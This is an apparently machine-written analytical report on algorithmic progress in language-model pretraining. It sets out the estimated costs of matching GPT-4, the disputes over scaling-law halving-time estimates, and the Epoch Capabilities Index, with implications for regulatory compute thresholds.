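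To calculate a yearly efficiency gain from two models with equal compute and different scores, one also has to know how much compute the old methods would have needed for the new score. Epoch AI estimates this from how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's earlier GPT models, and gets a gain of around 2× to 5× a year. Over the 5.2 years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, that compounds to roughly 37× to 4,300×.

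A simple check gives a rate near the bottom of the range. GPT-4 used 67 times GPT-3's compute and scored 86.4% on MMLU, slightly more than gpt-oss-20b. If compute were the only difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3, the gain would be a little under 67-fold, or about 2.2× a year. But GPT-4 also used better methods, so a scaled-up GPT-3 would have needed more than 67 times the compute to match its score. The true rate is therefore higher, but we can only guess by how much.

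The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss-20b's advantage over GPT-3. gpt-oss-20b reasons in writing before it answers, and its score rises from 80.4% to 85.3% as it is allowed to reason for longer, while GPT-3 answered at once. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, measured only 69% for gpt-oss-20b. It scored the larger gpt-oss-120b even lower, at 66%, so problems with the test setup are a more likely explanation than a real weakness. Even 69% is far above GPT-3's score.

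Distillation is the more serious problem. OpenAI's abstract, reposted on Wizwand's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* page, describes both models as "trained using large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning". OpenAI had much stronger models to use as teachers, and the chip-hours presumably don't include the teachers' training. The rate of 2× to 5× a year therefore applies to developers who can distill from a stronger model. A developer without one could not count on getting 80% on MMLU for 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

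### The price of one final run

A public body that wanted to know the independent cost of matching GPT-4 could try it, using only raw text and published methods. Suppose first that it needed as much compute as OpenAI did. An H100 at 40% utilization performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take

2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 14 million H100-hours

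A GPT-4 run would cost about $28 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $42 million at the roughly $3 that Karpathy paid for nanochat. It would take 58 days on 10,000 chips.

Nobody should need that much compute today. A tenth of it, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, is a reasonable guess at what might be enough. That run would take 1.4 million H100-hours and cost $2.8 million at the lower price, and 1,000 chips would finish it in the same 58 days. The slow rate from the GPT-2 retraining runs puts the current requirement at around 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that reasoning techniques alone let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 2.1 million H100-hours, would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. It scores up to 90% on MMLU, although it too had help from a teacher model.

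These sums are tiny by the industry's standards. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, or about $28 million every six hours, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page.

### From one run to a whole project

The price above assumes the run works the first time and the chips never stop. If a public team lost as much time as Meta did with OPT-175B, the full-size run would cost $47 to $54 million instead of $28 million. A team today could expect to lose less time. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software recovered from 99% of them automatically.

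Trial runs usually take more compute than the final training run. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that experiments can take ten times as much compute as training the final model. Rough estimates for the two GPT-3-sized projects are lower. They put total compute, including the final run, at about four times that of the final run for GPT-3 and three and a half times for OPT-175B. OPT-175B needed this much even though Meta had GPT-3's published settings to start from.

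| Final run | H100-hours | Final run at $2 an hour | Whole project at 3.5 to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 14 million | $28 million | $97 to $280 million |
| 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 million | $2.8 million | $10 to $28 million |

These costs don't include staff or data. OPT-175B had a core team of about 11 people, so salaries would be a modest expense, but people who have done this before are scarce and AI companies pay them very well. Raw web text is cheap, but the data used later in training is expensive, such as worked answers from experts and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI believes OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on such data. A model trained without any of it might match GPT-4's pretraining loss and still do much worse on the tests people care about.

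### A yearly test on public computers

Governments have paid for language models before, on a smaller scale. BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer, under a public allocation, according to *BLOOM* (2022). *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) explains how its designers planned around a fixed budget of 1 million A100-hours. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the full-size GPT-4 run would need about 44 such budgets, and the run at a tenth of the size would need between four and five. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, received a more ordinary grant on the same machine. Its training took 99,648 GPU-hours over 17 days, according to *CroissantLLM* (2024), and even the smaller GPT-4 run would need 44 times that.

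The largest public supercomputers could do it. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has more than 60,000 Intel GPUs. If each did a quarter as much useful work as the H100s in the calculation above, the whole machine would finish the full-size run in under six weeks and the smaller one in about four days. Argonne's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a talk on lessons from real runs there, covers failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts at length, so the staff know the problems that held up OPT-175B. But Aurora serves many fields of science, and a regulator would have to displace other work to use the whole machine for even a few days, so renting 1,000 chips for two months would be simpler.

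A regulator could therefore afford the smaller test every year, at $10 to $28 million for the first one and probably less afterwards, once the team and software exist. Adding runs at a third and a tenth of that size would increase the cost of final runs by less than half and would show how quickly scores rise with compute. The full-size version would cost a large part of many agencies' budgets and would only confirm what GPT-4 already shows, that 2 × 10^25 FLOP is enough.

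The main advantage of such a test is that the regulator would control its inputs. It could exclude the outputs of other models as far as possible, and so measure the compute needed to reproduce the capability independently, which figures from released models rarely show. However, a public team would know only the published methods, so its result would probably be higher than the compute the leading companies need. A threshold based on that result would be too high to catch the most efficient of them.

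The test is also much more informative when it succeeds. If the model matches GPT-4 with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a threshold meant to cover GPT-4's capability can be no higher than that. If the model falls short, as OPT-175B did, the cause could be too little compute, poor data or a badly chosen learning rate, so the regulator would have no good reason to leave its threshold unchanged.

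## Language-model loss from 2012 to 2023: a scaling-law fit and its critics

Retraining old models gives solid figures, but only for a handful of models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a formula to published results for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, separating the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. It found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The GPT-2 reproductions gave a yearly fall of only 1.6 to 1.8-fold. Critics have since questioned both the size of the estimate and whether a single yearly rate makes sense.

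### Adding the year to a scaling law

The Chinchilla formula is an example of a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. With letters in place of DeepMind's fitted numbers, it reads

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that more compute cannot remove, and the other two terms are the errors from too few parameters (N) and too few tokens (D). The exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink. With DeepMind's β of 0.28, for example, ten times as many tokens roughly halves the third term.

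This formula describes one set of methods. To let the methods improve, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by efficiency factors that grow each year:

loss = E + A / (N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D × t))^β

The variable t is the number of years since a reference date. The growth rates g_N and g_D describe how fast developers get better at using parameters and data. If g_D is 0.69, then e^(g_D) is about 2, and the amount of text needed for the same result halves each year. The product N × e^(g_N × t) is the model's effective number of parameters, meaning the number it would need to perform as well with the methods of the reference date. Effective data is defined the same way.

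Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. They could use only about 231, because many papers leave out the number of parameters or the size of the training set. The test texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2) and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. Papers usually report results on these texts as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the main analysis, they kept at most three models per paper, so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate.

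They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred version explains about 91% of the variation in the models left out. It lets A and B differ between test texts but uses the same exponents and growth rates for all. It also sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. They report that this choice made little difference to the halving time, although it matters for one of the criticisms below.

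### From the fit to a halving time

The efficiency of parameters doubles every ln 2 / g_N years, and the efficiency of data every ln 2 / g_D years. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a saving in parameters multiplies with a saving in data, and the two growth rates add up:

halving time for compute = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

Suppose parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12. After two years, a developer would need half the parameters and a quarter of the text, so an eighth of the compute. The compute needed would have halved three times in 24 months, or once every 8 months.

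The preferred fit gives a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gives 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. Ho and colleagues also checked whether the pace changed during the period. Progress seemed clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but other dividing years showed little difference, and they did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

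The uncertainty grew when they updated the data. The abstract of the later conference version, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, still gives 8 months, but with an interval of 2 to 22 months. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives nearly the same range as yearly factors, 1.5× to 64×, around an unchanged estimate of 3×. The abstract calls this a 90% interval, and the essay calls it a 95% interval. Whitfill, whose criticism comes next, also found a bug in the study's code, but Ho says fixing it changed the numbers very little.

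Even the original interval may be too narrow, because developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate in a fit. Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. They also cannot separate better data from better use of data, and the papers they drew on didn't all measure perplexity in the same way.

The researchers were also cautious about long extrapolations. If compute requirements had halved at this pace from 2014 to 2023, the gain would be about 22,000×, but they did not see a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. Few early teams could afford the large runs that would have shown one. The researchers also doubted that anyone could match a much larger model by applying all the modern methods to a very small one, because some methods may help only at large scale.

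Finally, the study covers only pretraining, leaving out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and techniques such as prompting a model to reason in steps. Ho's essay cites an estimate that most individual techniques of this kind save 5× to 30× in compute. There is little evidence for the yearly rate of improvement beyond an informal estimate of 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles would hardly reflect such improvements.

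### Laboratories that are not equally efficient

In Ho and colleagues' formula, efficiency depends only on the date, so a university group and OpenAI publishing on the same day would have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this is hard to believe and that it can bias the result because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

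The bias could go in either direction. If the developers with the largest datasets also have the best methods, the fit will attribute some of the effect of those methods to data, overestimating the importance of data and underestimating progress in methods. The opposite will happen if developers with good methods use less data because they can already beat their competitors without it.

Whitfill simulated the effect to see how large it might be, using the study's real dates and dataset sizes. He set the true rate of progress in data efficiency at 45% a year and gave each model a random advantage or disadvantage in methods. The fit estimated progress at 16.5% a year when that advantage had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking these exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

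Whitfill's most quoted figure comes from comparing two estimates of β, the exponent that measures how much extra data helps. The fit finds g_D by dividing the yearly improvement in loss by β. Ho and colleagues estimate β at around 0.04, while Whitfill takes 0.37 from experiments that hold the methods fixed, where this kind of bias cannot arise. Dividing by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the estimated progress about nine times slower. If this applied to compute as a whole, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years.

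Ho accepts the objection in his essay, where he calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and concedes that growth could be up to nine times slower than he estimated. He may be conceding too much, because the two exponents measure different things. In DeepMind's formula, β applies only to the error from too little data, not to the unavoidable loss E. Ho and colleagues set E to zero, so their β has to describe the fall in the whole loss.

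GPT-3 shows how much this matters. By DeepMind's formula, the error from too little data is 0.25 out of a total loss of 2.00. An exponent of 0.28 on that part works out to

0.28 × 0.25 / 2.00 ≈ 0.035

on the whole loss, which is very close to 0.04. For a much smaller model, with 100 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the same calculation gives 0.14, so the difference in form explains less of the gap there. But setting E to zero shrinks the yearly improvement in loss by the same proportion as β, so the ratio between them should stay about right. Replacing β alone then makes the correction too large. Whitfill himself calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

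His general point still holds, though. Nobody knows the direction or size of the bias, and collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal either. He recommends experiments in which the researchers assign methods to models.

### Retraining LSTMs and transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where a gain of 22,000× could have come from. They began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, a model of the type introduced in 2017 and now used by practically all language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

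Most components saved little compute. A newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5%. The largest savings, just under twofold each, came from a better optimizer and from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range.

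The savings also did not multiply as expected. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four old components at once. Multiplying the individual results predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They explain that an old component can perform worse in a modern model than in its original one because the parts don't fit together. Testing one old component at a time therefore exaggerated what each improvement contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than 10× at this scale, and estimates from other papers added less than another 10×. The combined gain is under 100×, far short of 22,000×.

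They then looked at whether the savings grow with scale by comparing the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can draw directly on all the earlier tokens. They trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. According to Ho, the runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTMs staying below 10^17.

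An LSTM needs 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the loss that the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to reach the loss that the transformer reaches with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The second figure is less certain because it relies on extending the LSTM's fitted curve by almost a factor of ten, to nearly 8 × 10^17 FLOP, which is more compute than any of the LSTM runs used. The modern and retro transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

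### Why there is no single rate

On a graph with training compute along the bottom and avoidable loss up the side, both on scales that go up by factors of ten, each design's scaling law is a straight line sloping downward. The LSTM's line lies to the right of the transformer's. The horizontal distance between the lines at any given loss shows how much less compute the transformer needs to reach that loss.

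The transformer's line is steeper, so the distance between the lines grows as the loss falls, and the amount of compute the transformer saves depends on the scale. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the lines would be parallel and one number would describe the saving at every scale, because the formula's efficiency factors depend on the date and not on the size of the model.

In the fit, avoidable loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's compute saving grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies it by about 2.4.

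This can look like steady invention even when methods aren't changing. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the field switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing but the size of its models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grew tenfold over those years because of the larger runs, a fit like Ho's would yield a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 1.4-fold a year.

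Gundlach and colleagues also show that the estimated rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline. They consider a series of transformers that use the same method but more compute each year. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

### What two changes contributed

Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they take as the frontier in 2025, and get a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers (846×) and the Chinchilla rule (nearly 10×) account for 91% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The other changes they include contribute a combined factor of about 2.5. Most of that is a twofold saving, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

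The figure for the Chinchilla rule probably overstates how much compute the rule saved in practice. It assumes that developers had exactly followed Kaplan scaling, the earlier advice from OpenAI researchers. By the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, a developer with GPT-3's compute would have trained a model of about 510 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla rule would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 11. OpenAI actually trained a much smaller model on more text, so the reduction is only the factor of three worked out earlier. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of two to four for large models.

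For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get a total of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year. They say this leaves only a factor of 3.2 unexplained in Ho's 22,000×. But Ho's figure starts in 2014, and a halving time of 8.4 months over the full eleven years would give more than 50,000×, so the unexplained factor is closer to eight. Better training data, which the experiments did not test, may account for some of it.

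The total is also very sensitive to the slopes of the two lines. In a revised appendix, where the estimate for 2023 is 3,360×, the researchers change the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. The total then ranges from 485× to 35,860× if they hold the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if they don't. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case.

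Ho finds the argument plausible but calls the extrapolation heroic, since it extends at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the slopes of the lines might change with scale. He also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale-dependent methods. Gundlach and colleagues add that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and nobody has put comparable effort into large LSTMs.

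*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive evidence against a constant multiplier, but offers another explanation for it. Developers may have designed methods for large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the past pattern would be weak evidence of how developers would respond to a limit on compute.

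### Newer evidence on scale

Other work supports the claim that some methods help more at large scale, though it doesn't confirm the exact slopes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson and colleagues, sorts the major innovations of the past decade by whether their benefit depends on compute, and tests several of them at two model sizes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes the same experiments, which used a GPT-2 of about 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, has helped models of all sizes. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, makes little difference to small models but helps large ones a great deal.

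Mixture-of-experts may also belong with the scale-dependent methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold compute saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ, but both papers find that the saving grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had counted it as a constant factor of two. The notes also mention a paper reporting that filtering the training data helps small runs but eventually hurts as compute increases.

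The larger experiment of 2026 is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe and an imitation of its data, and trained models with combinations of the two, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the oldest, and the newest dataset needed 12 times less than the oldest.

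Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44×, so here too the gains overlap. The yearly rate is slightly below the rate from the GPT-2 reproductions and about half of Ho's threefold rate.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than Ho's. Their runs are too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and they didn't test longer inputs or better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). They also chose only one recipe and one dataset to represent each year. The difference is roughly what we would expect from Gundlach and colleagues' argument, since every recipe from 2019 on is already a transformer. But the experiment doesn't include an LSTM, so it cannot test how the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows, and it goes only ten times beyond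 the largest transformer runs in the earlier study.

### Applying the rates to GPT-4

The table applies these rates to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the 45 months from March 2023 to December 2026.

| Basis for the rate | Halving time | Compute to match GPT-4 now |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8.4 months | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Original 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
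| Interval with updated data | 2 to 22 months | 3.5 × 10^18 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Central estimate, nine times slower | 6.3 years | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Patel and Han, recipe and data together | 18 months | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the two largest changes | 6 years | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

We can dismiss the lowest figure, 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, because it would mean that matching GPT-4 takes a tenth of the compute that nanochat's $73 run used to match GPT-2. The rest of the range still gives regulators very different options. At the central rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, but at a ninth of that rate it will stay above the threshold until late 2029.

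Ho's central rate probably does not apply to GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues found that it mixes new methods with the growing benefit of old ones as models get larger, and only new methods reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4. They define the gain from a new method as f(C), where C is the compute that the old method used. After the switch, matching a model trained with compute C takes C / f(C). For a fixed reference model, C never changes, so each new method lowers the requirement once, by whatever it saves at that scale. The requirement does not fall further when other developers train larger models.

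GPT-4 is also already a transformer, so a follower gets no further saving from the biggest change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. OpenAI may already have applied the Chinchilla rule too. Ho and colleagues mention a rumor that GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model. If so, at least some of the saving from that design is also unavailable to a follower. The rest of Gundlach and colleagues' list amounts to a factor of about 2.5 over eight years, or 12% a year, which is the basis for the table's last row.

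That row is almost certainly too pessimistic. It leaves out better data, which accounted for most of Patel and Han's gain, and all progress in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also leaves out any scale-dependent method that developers have found since 2023, which could save far more compute at GPT-4's scale than a small experiment would show. For pretraining alone, the most reasonable estimate from this evidence seems to be 5 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the range between the original 8.4-month rate and the 18-month rate.

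No controlled experiment comes close to that scale. GPT-4 used 2 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. It used about 20 million times as much as the largest transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' study, and more than 200 million times as much as the LSTMs. Even Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation reaches only a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. Ho and colleagues' data reach further because they include models such as Gopher, which used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but GPT-4 used about 36 times as much as that.

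If efficiency gains depend on scale, a regulator's fixed compute threshold would last longer. Forethought calculates that efficiency improved only 155× from 2017 to 2025 at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400× for developers who kept increasing their compute. At constant compute, efficiency therefore doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Forethought gives the example of a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and, because efficiency improves threefold a year, would also restrict research into better methods. It argues that the case for restricting research is weaker if efficiency improves much more slowly under a cap. This assumes that developers under a cap would keep looking for the same kinds of methods as before. If they turned to methods for small runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests they might, the cap would lose its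 effect sooner.

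## The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating the trend from many benchmarks

Unlike pretraining loss, benchmark scores reflect the work a developer does after pretraining. But newer models soon answer nearly every question on a given benchmark correctly, so it can no longer rank them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Ho's 2024 study of loss data. But the estimate relies on very little data about how capability rises with compute, and other reasonable analysis choices give anything from under 3× to 20× a year.

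### Why one benchmark runs out

Two models of very different ability can get the same score on a benchmark if the questions are far too hard or far too easy for both. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a test of common sense from 2019. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to the maximum score. Estimating a trend in compute requires comparing models from a longer period on a single scale.

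Examiners have a similar problem when students sit different exams. If enough students sit both, examiners can use their results to estimate how much harder one exam is than the other and place all the students on the same scale. Statisticians call this item response theory, and they normally apply it to individual questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to overall benchmark scores because many benchmarks don't publish results question by question.

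### Putting 179 models on one scale

The formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores climb from near 0% to near 100% as models get more capable.

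Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what they would have had if all 179 models had been tested on all 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then found the values of C, D and α that best fit the remaining scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend in capability comes from the scores themselves.

Adding 1 to every C and every D would not change any predicted score, so the scale needs a fixed point. The researchers gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, then has a capability of 1.60, and its predicted score on WinoGrande is

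σ(1 × (1.60 − 0)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.60) ≈ 0.83

or 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which gives 93%. The whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is worth only ten percentage points on this easy test. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would get 5% and GPT-5 would get 54%.

A single number per model describes benchmark performance fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. But some of its errors are consistent, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images.

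### From capability to compute

Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Some of that came from larger training runs and some from better methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues used a second formula:

C = k × log F + b

F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The parameter k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods. The parameter b captures whatever compute doesn't explain, so it tracks the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

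The best way to find k is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods and data, because then only compute can explain the differences in capability. The researchers had enough data for three such families, each with four models: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

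With k settled, they calculated b for the other models. Among the record-setting models, leaving out those made by distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in compute is therefore

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6×, a halving time of less than five months. The arbitrary choice of WinoGrande as the fixed point does not affect this result, since stretching the scale would change k and Δb in the same proportion.

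The researchers also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. This gave an estimate of 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. This figure is arguably more relevant to estimating the compute needed to match GPT-4, since a developer trying to use as little compute as possible would copy the most efficient methods available. It is also more prone to error. A model can have the highest b because its developer was unusually efficient, but also because someone underestimated its compute or because its developer trained it heavily for the tests.

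Ho and colleagues looked for signs of that last problem by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies publish their scores with benchmarks they ignore. They estimated models to be 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it matters more for compute estimates than for rankings, because it corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute (exp(0.12 / 0.168) ≈ 2). Epoch AI also reports some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimize harder for benchmarks. Those are often the models whose training compute outsiders can calculate.

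### Small changes in k, large changes in the answer

The table shows the yearly rate for other values of k, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column applies each rate to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP over the 45 months to December 2026, which assumes the trend continued after November 2025, when the study's data end.

| Models used to find k | k | Δb per year | Yearly fall in compute | Compute to match GPT-4 now |
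|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |

The rounded values for LLaMA 3.1 give 28× rather than the published 20×, but rounding can explain the difference. The paper gives the range across the three families as 1× to 50×. Ho's later essay, *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, lists it as 2× to 50×, which excludes the possibility of no progress (1×).

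The rate is so sensitive because k affects it twice. The published figures imply that the record-setting models used about 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler reported. Of the 0.55 units of yearly progress, k × log 4.5 then comes from extra compute and the rest from better methods, so that

yearly fall in compute ≈ exp(0.55 / k) / 4.5

This shortcut gives 22× for a k of 0.12, 3.5× for 0.20 and 2.7× for 0.22, all close to the paper's results. When k is smaller, extra compute explains less of the progress, so better methods have to explain more. Each unit of capability also corresponds to more compute.

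Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 family's unusually low k, but they found no good reason to exclude it. Distilling the smaller models would have raised their scores and flattened the slope. As far as the researchers know, Meta did not do this. By the shortcut above, excluding the family would lower the central estimate to about 4×.

For the last row of the table, one line is fitted through all the models with compute estimates, instead of relying on three families. This uses far more data but has a known bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fitted effect of compute includes some of the gains from methods. That makes k too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The fit gives 2.7×, compared with the central 6×. For the most efficient models, it gives 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8), compared with 9×.

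The researchers also tried an ordinary regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together, and got 20× a year (7 to 40). The regression has the same weakness as the fit to loss data, because compute and methods improved at the same time.

Even at the slower rates, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP soon after the model's release, in August 2023 at 6× a year or December 2023 at 2.7×. The choice of k matters much more for where a threshold would have to be today, which ranges from 3 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the table's last column.

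All these figures depend on the assumption that a new method raises b and leaves k unchanged, so that it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that this is wrong for at least some methods. Ho and colleagues accept that the saving could differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, but they had too little data to test this. Data is scarce partly because outsiders know the training compute of few closed models. According to a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI also gives priority to testing leading models, so its data on smaller ones is patchy.

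### Following single bands of capability

As a check, the researchers also measured the fall in compute without using k. They took a narrow band of capability, 0.3 units wide, and found the first model in it with known training compute, then each later model in the band that used less compute than any before it. They fitted a line through these models if there were at least three.

| Capability band | Models in band | Yearly fall in compute |
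|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

The median rate is about 10×, reasonably close to the main estimate, but the rates range from 2× to 400×. Ho and colleagues consider the method quite unreliable.

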